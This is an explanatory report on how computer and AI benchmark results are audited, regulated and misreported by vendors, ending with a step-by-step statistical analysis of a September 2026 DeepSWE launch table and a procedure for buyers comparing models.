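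The threat of expulsion from the TPC has little effect on companies that don't want to be members, and membership has fallen. In the 1990s the TPC reported 40 to 45 members. TPC (2020) listed 20 full and 4 other members, only two of them cloud vendors, and Szárnyas counts about 21 in 2026. Takeovers explain part of the decline. When Oracle was fined, the members included Sun, Sybase, Greenplum, Netezza and Vertica, and larger companies bought all five within two years.

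The pricing rules also suit cloud services poorly. Vendors must include round-the-clock support with a four-hour response and calculate costs over three years, while many cloud customers pay only for the minutes they use. TPC-DS appeared in 2011, but no one completed an audit for it until Cisco did in 2018. A vendor can also run the TPC's queries without an audit and publish its own timings, as Snowflake did in its dispute with Databricks.

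Audits are also slow. Szárnyas works with a similar council for graph databases, which store networks of connected records, and reports that its audits usually take three to four months, sometimes because a vendor hasn't read the specification properly. ClickBench, by contrast, lets anyone add a result, and a fast system finishes the test in under 20 minutes. It covers more than 75 systems, far more than the TPC's audited tests have ever covered for analytical databases, but ClickHouse, the database vendor that wrote and maintains it, competes with other vendors whose systems are tested.

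### MLPerf and the two divisions

MLPerf measures how fast computers train and run AI models. It belongs to MLCommons, a consortium with more than 130 members, including the main chip makers. The inference tests, which measure how fast a system runs a trained model, have two divisions. In the closed division, all vendors must run the same model on the same data and reach a set accuracy, usually at least 99% of the reference version's. Vendors can adapt the software to their chips and use shorter number formats, but they can't retrain the model. The open division lets them change or replace the model, which allows new ideas but makes the results hard to compare.

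These rules would have narrowed the dispute between AMD and NVIDIA over the H100. NVIDIA would have submitted the H100 with its own software and AMD would have submitted the MI300X, so neither would have had to set up the other's product. The accuracy target would have limited what either could gain from a less precise number format.

After MLPerf's submission deadline, the companies that submitted results examine one another's entries. They can exclude an entry by a two-thirds vote, for example if they judge it deceptive, but the rules discourage arguing over details just to disqualify a competitor. Vendors have the knowledge and motive to find a rival's mistakes. But any strict precedent would also apply to their own entries, so they may be lenient about tricks that many of them use.

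Under MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines*, a vendor can compare an MLPerf result only with another MLPerf result from a compatible version of the same test. The vendor must state any difference in division or number of chips, and say whether each result is verified.

Vendors still decide which MLPerf tests to enter. In MLPerf Inference 6.0, published in April 2026, only NVIDIA submitted results for every model, according to Tae Kim's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*. AMD skipped DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model on which NVIDIA was strongest. On GPT-OSS-120B, AMD reported that its MI355X chip was 11% to 15% faster than NVIDIA's B200 but reached only 82% to 91% of the speed of the newer B300. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* reports that AMD entered a video model in the open division, so that result isn't directly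 comparable. AMD also quoted a better result from after the deadline and noted that MLCommons had not verified it.

AMD told Kim that it intended to submit results for DeepSeek in the future, and it did so in the next round, version 6.1, in September 2026 (*Posts by Neha Mathews*, AMD blog, 2026). A fixed list of tests makes such gaps obvious, which gives vendors some reason to fill them. A missing benchmark is much easier to overlook in an AI developer's launch table.

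Google, a founding member of MLCommons, has partly withdrawn. It submitted its Trillium chip in April 2025 but entered none of its own AI chips in the next two rounds, although MLCommons' *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* still lists it as a participant. The chip maker Cerebras was also absent from version 6.0. Participation fell from 27 organizations in September 2025 (insideHPC, *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results*, 2025) to 24 the following April. A company's absence isn't evidence that its chips are slow. Google didn't have to take part, and it may have had better uses for its engineers' time.

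Peer review also doesn't stop vendors from optimizing heavily for the listed models. NVIDIA made the same hardware up to 2.7 times as fast on DeepSeek-R1 in six months by improving its software. Customers who run that model benefit directly, but those who run a less popular model may see a smaller gain.

### Who verifies AI models, and who pays

Developers of AI models have no equivalent of SPEC or the TPC. The closest thing on a single benchmark is verification by ARC Prize, which runs the model on unpublished tasks itself, reports the cost and presents only these results as verified. Its Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses work somewhat like SPEC's base and peak runs.

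ARC Prize cannot keep its tasks fully secret when it tests a model that runs only on the developer's servers, because it has to send the tasks there. It therefore calls such task sets "semi-private". It relies on the developer not to keep or study them, much as Arena relies on developers' written assurances about which model they will release.

Outside testers have their own interests, often because they need the developers they judge. OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath and CAISI's position as a US government agency are two examples, and other testers have commercial or practical ties:

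- Arena became a company in 2025, raised $100 million from investors and began selling evaluation services to the developers it ranks.
- Artificial Analysis sells research and private benchmarking to companies that build or buy AI.
- METR says it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, but it has accepted free access and computing credit.

None of this shows that a tester has changed a score. Companies also pay the TPC auditors who check their benchmark results and the accountants who check their finances. The bigger risk is probably that testers depend on developers for access. A tester that annoys a developer may get the next model a month later than competing testers, and may become more cautious without anyone asking it to. Funding from several sources would reduce this pressure, as would a written promise of access regardless of the results.

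### Proposals for audit trails and outside reporting

Two proposals from 2026 would bring AI benchmarks closer to the TPC's system. In one, Ganhotra calls for "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would record how people checked the benchmark, which requirements its hidden tests assume, what the benchmark's makers did about leaked answers and how much uncertainty remains. If one part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, readers would also see a separate score for that part. Nobody outside OpenAI can use its audits of the SWE-bench tests to recalculate a model's score without the broken tasks, because OpenAI published its overall findings but not its verdict on each task.

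Ganhotra would apply the same standard to developers' private benchmarks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on an internal coding test, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but it didn't describe the test's contents or give any rival's score. An audit trail could document what the test contained without revealing the questions. It would do less to address the choice of benchmarks or the use of unusual conditions in an otherwise sound test.

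The second proposal addresses those conditions by having an outside organization produce the launch scores. The developer would give the tester access to the nearly finished model at least a week before release and say which tests it wanted. The tester would commit in advance to publishing the results. If the developer preferred its own harness, the tester would run both that and a standard one. Developers, governments and donors would fund non-profit testers, but no single funder would control them and no developer would sit on their boards.

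Anthropic has changed how it runs SWE-bench Verified from one model to the next. It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks with three tools, and Claude 4 on all 500 with two tools and no extended reasoning. For Opus 4.6 it turned reasoning on and averaged 25 runs, and for Opus 4.7 it averaged five runs at maximum effort. Each choice is defensible, but readers comparing the scores can't tell how much of the progress came from the model rather than the setup.

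One objection is cost. Fable 5.2 averages $44.70 a task on FrontierCode at maximum effort, and at that rate, running 100 tasks five times would cost about $22,000 for one model on one benchmark. Large developers can easily afford this and already pay for similar runs, but a university releasing an open-weight model would need a subsidy or a shorter list of tests.

Delay is a more serious problem. New models appear so frequently that an audit as slow as those for graph databases would often describe a model customers had stopped using. Automated tests could realistically take a week if nothing breaks. But if the developer makes last-minute changes, the score would apply to the previous week's version, repeating the problem with o3 on a smaller scale. The tester could publish a provisional score and rerun a sample of the tasks on the released model.

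Access is another problem, because developers guard unreleased models closely and each additional tester could leak them. Testers also have to know that the model they reach over the internet is the one customers will get, which is difficult to prove. These problems seem manageable, since developers already give outside groups early access for some safety tests.

The hardest question is why a developer that benefits from choosing its own test conditions would agree to outside testing. Car crash tests are an encouraging precedent. When the European program Euro NCAP began in 1997, manufacturers complained that no car could earn its top rating. Volvo earned it within months, which gave other manufacturers a reason to compete for it. Large customers could have a similar effect by requiring outside scores before they sign a contract.

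### Licences that forbid publishing results

Some vendors' licences contain a DeWitt clause, which forbids customers to publish benchmark results without the vendor's permission. The clause is named after David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. In 1983 DeWitt, Dina Bitton and Carolyn Turbyfill published a systematic comparison of several database systems, in which Oracle's did badly. By DeWitt's account, Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, called the head of DeWitt's department to complain and wanted DeWitt fired. Oracle then put the ban in its licence, and other database companies copied it.

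Vendors can reasonably argue for such a term because outsiders often set up a database badly, and a vendor that sees the results first can correct the mistakes. But the clause also lets the vendor block publication. If it approves only the results it likes, the published record will be biased even if every test in it was fair, as happened when drug companies left unfavorable trials unpublished. For decades database researchers have avoided the problem by calling commercial products "System X" or "DBMS-Y", which makes the results useless to buyers.

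In 2003 a New York court stopped the software company Network Associates from using a similar ban on publishing test results and reviews. The court found the ban deceptive because it was worded as if "rules and regulations" outside the contract imposed it, so the decision didn't settle whether a plainly worded clause would be valid. The US Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids terms in standard contracts that stop individuals from publishing reviews or performance assessments. The Act's protection for companies that test business software is less clear.

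Many cloud companies have replaced the ban with conditions. Amazon's terms let customers publish benchmarks of its services if they disclose everything needed to repeat the test. In return, Amazon may test the customer's products and publish the results, even if the customer's licence forbids it. Google Cloud has used similar terms. Databricks dropped its DeWitt clause in November 2021, during its dispute with Snowflake, and adopted a similar reciprocal rule. But Microsoft's SQL Server licence has long required written approval before anyone discloses a benchmark result.

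The best-known restriction in AI services is on using a model's answers to develop competing models. OpenAI and Anthropic have both prohibited this, but they have not generally banned publishing test scores. When Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025 for breaking its terms, it said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests, as was standard in the industry. Testers of AI models are in a much better position than database researchers were in the 1980s, but they still depend partly on the developer's goodwill, since it can close their accounts or change its terms.

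### Advertising law

In the United States, a company can sue a competitor under the Lanham Act over a false or misleading statement of fact in an advertisement. Courts don't treat vague praise as fact, so Anthropic's statement that Fable 5.2 "sets a new bar" would probably count as harmless exaggeration. A claim that it scored 49.1% against a rival's 42.8% is specific enough to be proved false. If an advertisement says that tests prove a claim, the competitor can win by showing that the tests don't prove it, without proving the claim false.

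Lawsuits are slow and expensive, so companies often complain instead to the National Advertising Division (NAD), which the advertising industry runs to police itself. IBM did so repeatedly over Oracle's advertisements. Oracle had claimed that one of its systems ran Oracle and Java software twice as fast as IBM's fastest computer. NAD found that this claim implied an advantage on all such software and over every version of that IBM computer, and that Oracle's evidence didn't support such a broad claim. BBB National Programs' *NAD Recommends Oracle Discontinue Certain Comparative Pricing Claims Against IBM* reports that a disclosure on Oracle's website could not fix the problem. NAD also wanted the advertisement itself to state that IBM's $4.5 million price included a separate storage unit.

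NAD reached the same conclusion about the claim "Exadata 20X Faster". Oracle stopped using the claim but said it would appeal, according to eWeek's *Oracle Exadata Ad Pulled After IBM Complaint*. In November 2012 NAD reviewed another Oracle advertisement, which promised $10 million if its server was not five times faster than IBM's. Oracle had already dropped the advertisement, which NAD called the right decision (BBB National Programs, *NAD Determines Oracle Acted Properly in Discontinuing Performance Claim*, 2012). Self-regulation got each advertisement withdrawn but didn't stop Oracle from publishing the next. NAD can't impose fines, though it can refer a company that ignores it to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

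Under a 2006 European Union directive, an advertisement that identifies a competitor must not mislead, and it must objectively compare features that are "material, relevant, verifiable and representative". Courts and authorities can require the advertiser to prove its factual claims. A single flattering benchmark might not be representative, and one that nobody else can run might not be verifiable. National courts decide such cases, and a competitor usually has to bring them.

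### The Pentium 4 case

When Intel launched the Pentium 4 in November 2000, reviewers found that the older Pentium III and AMD's Athlon beat it on several programs. A class action on behalf of buyers, *Skold v. Intel*, later accused Intel of hiding this by manipulating benchmarks. The plaintiffs said that Intel had secretly written tests that favored the new chip and passed them to reviewers as independent work. They also said Intel had paid software companies for changes that raised the Pentium 4's scores. Intel denied the allegations.

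Buyers can't sue under the Lanham Act, so they relied on state consumer law, with mixed results. In a related 2007 case, the Illinois Supreme Court rejected the argument that the name "Pentium 4" itself promised a faster chip than the Pentium III.

Intel settled the California case in 2014. It agreed to pay $15 to each eligible person who had bought a computer with an early Pentium 4, mostly between November 2000 and the end of 2001, and to give $4 million to educational charities. Residents of Illinois received nothing. Intel admitted no wrongdoing, and no court decided whether the benchmarks had been rigged.

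The FTC complained in 2009 that Intel's compiler produced slower programs for rivals' processors, which could also distort benchmarks built with it. Under a 2010 settlement, Intel had to tell software developers about this and set aside $10 million to help them rebuild their programs with other compilers. For years afterwards, Intel's performance claims carried a notice that the test software may have been optimized only for Intel's processors.

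## Judging one launch table step by step

In the first days of September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. All four companies reported a score on DeepSWE v1.1, a set of 113 long programming tasks from the company Datacurve. Marie observed in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (2026) that anyone who looked only at the published scores might have concluded that Muse was the best model for agentic coding and that Fable was far behind.

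| Model | Score | Who ran it | Harness | Effort setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 75.4% | Meta | mini-SWE-agent | Max |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | OpenAI or Datacurve | mini-SWE-agent, if the run was Datacurve's | Extra high, if the run was Datacurve's |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.7% | Google | mini-SWE-agent | High |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.4% | Anthropic | Not named | Max |

### Tracing the DeepSWE row

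Epoch AI explains that every model on Datacurve's public leaderboard uses the same harness, mini-SWE-agent, and attempts the full set of tasks four times. The developer site Tenten reports that Google and Meta both ran their own models with that harness.

It is less clear who ran Astra. OpenAI says it ran its GPT evaluations in its research environment or through its API. But LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1* shows that Datacurve's own result for Astra was also 74.1%. Two separate sets of runs would rarely agree to a tenth of a point, so both figures probably come from the same runs.

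Google and Meta took the rivals' scores from Datacurve's leaderboard. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* lists Claude Opus 5 at 74.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 73.0%, while OpenAI lists them at 73.7% and 72.7%. The leaderboard displays whole percentages, so Meta probably copied the rounded figures, which made its own lead look 0.3 points smaller.

OpenAI's row has a bigger problem because it appears to mix results from different testers. Its 67.4% for Fable 5.1 matches the score in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), but its scores for the other Claude models appear to come from Datacurve's leaderboard. The row therefore shows Fable 5.1 below the older Fable 5, which scored 69.9%.

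Opus 5's scores give a rough idea of how much the setup matters. In July, Anthropic reported a DeepSWE score of 68.8%. LLM Reference's entry doesn't name the model, but the date fits Opus 5. If it was Opus 5, it scored 4.9 points lower in Anthropic's setup than in Datacurve's. Adding 4.9 points to Fable 5.1's score would bring it to about 72%, close to the other three.

Anthropic left DeepSWE out of the launch table in *Made with Fable 5.1* and gave the score only in the System Card. There it objected that the hidden tests often fit a single reference solution and had rejected some equally good or more careful work by Fable. But Epoch AI describes the tests as checking what a program does rather than how it is written. Anthropic didn't say how many good solutions failed, so readers can't use its objection to correct the score. Like the browser makers, Anthropic may have looked harder for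 faults in a test that its product lost.

Meta's score, the highest in the row, came from the max setting, which customers could not use on launch day. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) reports that the setting would come later. TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding* reports that Meta was holding it back for extra safety testing.

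### Which leads could be chance

For one run of 113 tasks, the standard error is 4.1 points for Muse and 4.4 for Fable. If they had attempted separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be

√(4.1² + 4.4²) = 6.0 points

But they attempted the same tasks, so by Wang's rule of thumb the error on the difference between their scores is only about as large as the error on one score.

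| Lead | Size in points | Standard error, separate tasks | Standard error, same tasks | Lead in standard errors, same tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse over Astra | 1.3 | 5.8 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Muse over Gemini | 1.7 | 5.8 | 4.1 | 0.4 |
| Astra over Gemini | 0.4 | 5.8 | 4.1 | 0.1 |
| Muse over Fable | 8.0 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| Astra over Fable | 6.7 | 6.0 | 4.3 | 1.6 |
| Gemini over Fable | 6.3 | 6.0 | 4.3 | 1.5 |

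None of the six leads reaches two standard errors, roughly the usual threshold for statistical significance. The table overstates the error somewhat, because Anthropic averaged five runs and Datacurve averages four. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which has 70 tasks, Anthropic reports standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points after at least ten runs per task, while a single run would give 5 to 6. A similar reduction on DeepSWE would leave an error of about 3 points on each difference. The three leads over Fable would then just reach or pass the threshold, but the gaps between the other three models would still fall far short of it.

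Picking out the largest gap also exaggerates it. With an error of 3 to 4 points on each difference, the best and worst of four equally good models would be 4 to 6 points apart on average by chance. Fable's deficit may be more than luck, but Anthropic's different setup could explain most of it. The row is therefore poor evidence for any ranking of these four models.

Vendors that report a standard error don't always calculate it the same way. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 tasks, Anthropic ran Fable 15 times per task and reports standard errors of 1.6 to 2 points. The standard formula gives 1.6 if all 990 runs count as separate tasks. That is reasonable for predicting a repeat of the same test, but too small for judging how the model would do on other tasks. Astra scored 57.9% and Fable 55.8%, a gap that chance could easily explain by either method.

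### One model at 27% and 50%

The developers' tables also show different results for the same models on other tests. In OSWorld 2.0, a model must operate a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard, and in AutomationBench it must complete business workflows in a simulated company. The OSWorld figures below include partial credit for unfinished tasks.

| Test and model | Anthropic's figure | Meta's figure | OpenAI's figure |
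|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 5 | 75.4% | 68.3% | 70.2% |
| OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.6 Sol | Not given | 62.7% | 65.7% |
| AutomationBench, Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 50.3% | 26.9% |
| AutomationBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 46.7% | 18.1% |
| HealthBench Professional, Claude Fable 5 | 63.3% | Not given | 60.9% |
| HealthBench Professional, Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.1% | Not given | 58.1% |
| HealthBench Professional, Claude Opus 5 | 59.8% | Not given | 56.4% |

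The OSWorld difference has a documented cause. Anthropic used newer task files and added its own fixes to the tasks and the grading. It warned readers not to compare the results with earlier ones and left the rival's column blank. Marie found that Google had nevertheless copied the 75.4% into its own table. OpenAI used a subset of tasks that works offline, with Claude scores that the benchmark's creators had reproduced.

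On AutomationBench, Opus 5's score is 1.9 times as high in Meta's table as in Anthropic's, and Sol's is 2.4 times as high. Anthropic's figures come from the benchmark's leaderboard, which uses private tasks. Meta doesn't name the task set in its table, so it may have used easier public tasks or a more lenient scoring rule.

Opus 5 is ahead of Sol in every table that has both. This is encouraging but weak evidence that rankings are stable, because with only two models, the order would match by chance half the time. HealthBench Professional is a slightly better check, because OpenAI and Anthropic used different AI graders and got the same order for three models. Anthropic also cites a finding that changing the AI judge on DRACO, a test of research reports, can move scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the order.

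The ranking is less stable when the scoring rule changes. In Meta's OSWorld results, Opus 5 beats Muse by 68.3% to 66.9% with partial credit, but Muse wins by 32.0% to 31.4% when only fully completed tasks count. On HealthBench Professional, Fable 5 scores highest of the three Claude models with a penalty for long answers and lowest without it.

Ranks are therefore more trustworthy than absolute scores, provided that one party tested both models in the same way. The size of a lead is less reliable than the order. Opus 5 led Sol on AutomationBench by 7.3 points in Anthropic's table but by only 3.6 in Meta's. A company can't use either table to estimate what share of its workflows an agent would complete, since the answer for Opus 5 could be a quarter or a half.

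Comparing scores from different tables is even worse. On AutomationBench, Fable 5.1 scored 4.5 points above Opus 5 in Anthropic's table, while Muse scored 0.7 points below Opus 5 in Meta's. These gaps suggest that Fable is probably better than Muse at this test, even though Muse's 49.6% in Meta's table is 18 points higher than Fable's 31.4% in Anthropic's.

A model that appears in both tables can help a reader compare two others, but only roughly. Opus 5 scored 23.4 points higher in Meta's AutomationBench results than in Anthropic's, and Sol scored 27.1 points higher, so using one model's difference to adjust the other's score would have left an error of 3.7 points.

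### A decision procedure

A buyer can apply these checks to any row of a launch table in this order:

1. Check that the tested version and setting are on sale and that the test resembles the intended work. If not, skip the row.
2. Find out who produced each score, with which tasks, harness and scoring rule. If two scores come from different setups and no third model links them, discard the comparison.
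3. If the vendor ran its own product and took the rival's score from elsewhere, subtract 5 points from the lead. That is about the average reporting gap in Donahue's study, and about how far the two DeepSWE results for Opus 5 seem to differ.
4. Calculate the standard error of the difference and ignore any remaining lead smaller than two standard errors. For a test with about 100 tasks, this means roughly 8 points.
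5. Look for the same lead on another test of the same skill, run by someone with no competing product. If it appears there too, act on it.
6. Otherwise, treat the products as equal and choose by price or convenience. If a wrong choice would cost much more than a test, run one.

The 5 points are a rough allowance. They would be far too small for AutomationBench, where different setups changed scores by more than 20 points, and too large when both developers used the same harness.

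None of the DeepSWE leads passes the checks. Muse fails the first one on its launch day, and Fable's score came from a different setup. Astra and Gemini are 0.4 points apart, but Astra costs about 13 times as much per token. The price gap per task may be smaller, because Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* warns that Gemini sometimes uses more tokens to get a better result. On this evidence alone, a buyer should still try Gemini first.

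OpenAI's lead on FrontierCode is unreliable for a different reason. Astra scored 53.3% on the main set and Fable 5.1 scored 50.9%, but OpenAI had given Astra an extra instruction to avoid unrelated cleanup and produce code that was ready to merge. Anthropic reported Fable's score without such an instruction, although it had found that a similar one reduced Fable's unrequested changes, which the test penalizes. OpenAI disclosed the instruction and said it resembled one in its own coding product, so this was not cheating. Still, a 2.4-point lead is too small to show that Astra is better when only Astra had the instruction.

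Astra's lead on Terminal-Bench-Science, 64.6% to Fable's 52.6%, comes closer to passing. Subtracting 5 points from the 12-point lead leaves 7, just short of two standard errors, which would be about 8. A research group could reasonably try Astra first, but this result doesn't justify signing a long contract.

### How many tasks a buyer's own test needs

When two models attempt the same tasks, only those that one passes and the other fails help to separate them. If d is the share of such tasks and L is the smallest lead worth detecting, both as fractions, the number of tasks needed is about

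7.85 × d / L²

The factor 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real lead of that size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when the models are equal.

Snorkel AI (2026) provides a realistic value for d. On its coding test, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved 33 tasks. Between them they solved 55 different tasks, but all three solved only 13 of these. On average, then, a pair of these models had 19 solved tasks in common and disagreed on 28. Snorkel AI's percentages imply about 95 tasks in total, so d is about 28/95, or 0.3.

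| Smallest lead worth detecting | Tasks needed if d = 0.3 |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 59 |
| 15 points | 105 |
| 10 points | 236 |
| 5 points | 942 |

A test that can detect a 5-point lead is too large for most companies to run, and even 236 tasks can be expensive. *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models* (theanonymousone, 2026) reproduces a June copy of Datacurve's leaderboard, which lists an average cost per task of $21.63 for Fable 5 and $7.23 for GPT-5.5. At those prices, running both models on 236 tasks of similar length would cost about $6,800, not counting task preparation.

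Adding tasks usually reduces the standard error more than repeating them. For two-thirds of the tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science, a given model succeeded in at least 80% of runs or at most 20%, so repeating a task mostly gave the same result. Fable 5.1's score had a standard error of about 4 points after ten runs of each of 70 tasks. The same number of runs spread over 700 different tasks would have reduced it to about 2.

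With only 30 suitable tasks, a buyer's test will reliably detect only leads of about 28 points or more. The test is still worth running because it can expose a faulty setup or a kind of mistake the buyer can't accept. The buyer should set the tasks, the scoring rule and the smallest useful lead before seeing any results, and should not keep adding tasks until the preferred model wins.

Readers can also rerun a public test. Harbor, a framework for testing agents, hosts instructions for running DeepSWE with the same harness as the leaderboard. One example command runs ten randomly chosen tasks, enough to check the installation but far too few to compare models.

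### How well the procedure did

Datacurve's September 22 leaderboard listed Astra at 74.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 73.8%. These scores support treating the two as tied on DeepSWE, although Astra's is probably not a new measurement.

But Astra was better than Gemini at coding in general, scoring 67.0 to Gemini's 61.2 on a separate coding index from Artificial Analysis that OpenAI included in its launch table. The procedure's fifth step would have revealed this difference, which is a good reason for a buyer who tries Gemini first to test Astra as well. Opus 5 scored 68.1 on the same index, slightly above Astra, although OpenAI called Astra the best model for software engineering to date.

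Fable came last on DeepSWE but scored higher than Muse and Astra on two other tests. On Artificial Analysis's broader index, Fable 5.1 scored 66, and Muse scored 61 in the setting that customers could buy. OpenAI's table gives Astra 61.2 and Gemini 58.7 on that index. On Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a later test of tax work, Fable passed 9.6% of attempts, Astra 4.8% and Muse 3.6%.

These tests cover different skills, so they can't prove that Fable's DeepSWE score was too low. But they do suggest that it was correct to keep Fable in consideration despite that row, as the procedure did. The procedure was less useful for finding a winner, and a buyer who needed to pick a model for programming in September would still have had to run a test.

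The same problem came up in November. LLM Reference lists Fable 5.2 sixth on DeepSWE with 74.3%, behind two versions of Meta's newer Muse Wonder, which scored 79.0% and 78.8%. Anthropic again ran the test itself and did not name the harness. If its setup still produces scores about 5 points lower than Datacurve's, Fable 5.2 is roughly level with the leaders, but only a run with the leaderboard's harness could confirm that.
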